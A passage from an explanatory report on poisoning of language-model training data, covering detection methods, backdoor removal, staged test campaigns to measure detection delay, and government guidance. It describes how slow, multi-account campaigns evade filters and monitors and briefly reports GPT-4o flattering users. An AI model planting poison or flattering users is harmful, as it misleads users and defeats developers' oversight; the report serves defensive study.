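The method doesn't need records of how each file affected the weights, which large developers typically don't keep. But it relies on the poisoned code containing a recognizable flaw. It wouldn't work as well for the water filter, because a search for text praising the filter would return the honest reviews along with the planted ones. The method also assumes that users report problems honestly, so an operator with many accounts could try to skew the results with false reports.

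Methods based on *gradients*, the changes to the weights that each item would cause, can find harmful examples that look harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) examined models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of the training examples with those of the models' harmful answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a random insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a random secure one 87% of the time for one model but only 60% for another. Neither rate would be high enough to pick out a few hundred planted items among millions.

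Their method is fast, though. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, processing the 9.7 billion web documents left after the Olmo team removed duplicates would take about 14 months on the same chips, or about four days on 800 of them. These estimates are rough, because the time also depends on document length and model size.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports another test, using 5,000 instructions, of which 5% contained a trigger and a changed answer. Gradient methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method based on the model's internal representations of the text identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. But the trigger was simple, and a planted opinion might leave a much fainter trace.

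### Removing the poison

Finding most of the poison may not be enough. Suppose an operator has planted 1,000 documents for a backdoor that needs 250, and the developer finds 70% of them. The remaining 300 would recreate the backdoor when the developer retrains. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites earlier research that found this problem and presents a way to remove a trigger from a trained model when only some of the poison is known. The method reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it was built on.

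This kind of *unlearning* could save the cost of a new training run, but it is unreliable. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers, assuming the owner had already identified the poison. The results varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. When the number of mislabeled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer preserved the model's accuracy.

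The alternative is to restore an older model. OpenAI did this in about a day when GPT-4o began flattering users, because it knew which update had caused the problem. A slow campaign may have affected every update since it began. If a company updates its chatbot monthly and detects the campaign after ten updates, the last clean version is ten months old. The company could restore that version or, if it has kept the rest of the training data, repeat all ten updates without the suspect data.

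### Measuring the delay with planted items

A defender can learn how long detection takes by staging a test campaign, without waiting for a real one. The defender writes a few hundred harmless comments that favor one product and keeps a private list of them. A small team then adds them to a copy of the incoming data at, say, 15 a week, without telling the analysts who watch for campaigns. The detection delay is the time until the analysts raise an alarm about the right product. The team can use the list to see how many of the comments the analysts find, and to make sure none reaches a public model.

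For votes, the company can put test accounts into a copy of its logs and check whether its monitors link them. It should repeat the test at several speeds and on several subjects, because one quick detection could be luck. Even if the analysts caught all of 20 test campaigns in time, the true rate of missed campaigns could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

An invented brand is a safe subject for the planted comments, but they would be unusually easy to notice because nobody else writes about it. A real product with a normal amount of honest discussion gives a fairer test, as long as the planted comments stay inside the private copy. Even then, the result applies only to campaigns like those the team thought of.

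No published test seems to measure detection delay this way, although researchers have planted or tracked marked text for other purposes. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through the pipeline used to build FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and the pipeline kept 13% of it. It kept 1.6% of the text that imitated technical documentation, compared with 0.3% of real documentation of similar length. This shows that a filter can keep a larger share of poisoned text than of the real text it imitates, but not how long a monitor would take to detect the poison.

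*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a training mix with 60,000 marked documents, or 0.01% of the total. Some contain triggers, and others are about fictional science. The team planted them for poisoning experiments but didn't pursue those experiments in the paper. The documents remain in the released data with a list of what they contain, so other researchers could use them to test scanners. Measuring the delay before a warning would also require the documents to arrive over time.

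Marks can also show whether a model trained on planted items. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes that authors hide marked passages in their documents, then question a model to find out whether it trained on them. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz and colleagues, 2025) used indirect poisoning for the same purpose. The researchers taught a model secret responses by altering less than 0.005% of the tokens, and could then detect the use of that data with near certainty. A developer could use such marks in a small private model to measure how much planted text gets past every filter.

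### What official guidance asks for

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint advice from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, mainly for organizations that use AI in their work. It recommends recording where data came from in a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite, and looking for anomalies before every round of training. It also advises developers to retest a model whenever they add new data or user feedback, and organizations that can't check web-crawled data properly to avoid it for now.

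Much of this would help after an alarm, because the ledger could show when each suspect item arrived and where it came from. But it would not show that one contractor ran all forty customer accounts.

The guidance is weakest on slow campaigns. It says gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. This may be true on average, since most data changes for innocent reasons, but an operator can choose to go slowly, as the Boiling Frog attack on network monitors showed 16 years earlier. Mistaking a slow campaign for drift would also increase the harm, because the recommended responses to drift include regularly retraining on the latest data, which would include the campaign's comments.

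Two other recommendations are less useful against a campaign than they appear. For web-crawled data, the NSA and its partners suggest the same consensus check as Carlini and colleagues, which a campaign of many accounts can fake. They also suggest outnumbering a small number of poisoned examples with clean data, but backdoor results from Souly and colleagues five months later cast doubt on that approach. The NSA and its partners do acknowledge that filtering at web scale is a "best-effort endeavor".

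The EU's AI Act turns some of this into law, but only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their security must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning. Systems that keep learning in use must also limit the risk that their biased outputs will influence their later inputs. That could cover a chatbot that learns from approval of its slanted answers, if it counted as high-risk. The article doesn't mention slow or coordinated campaigns and sets no time limit for detecting them.
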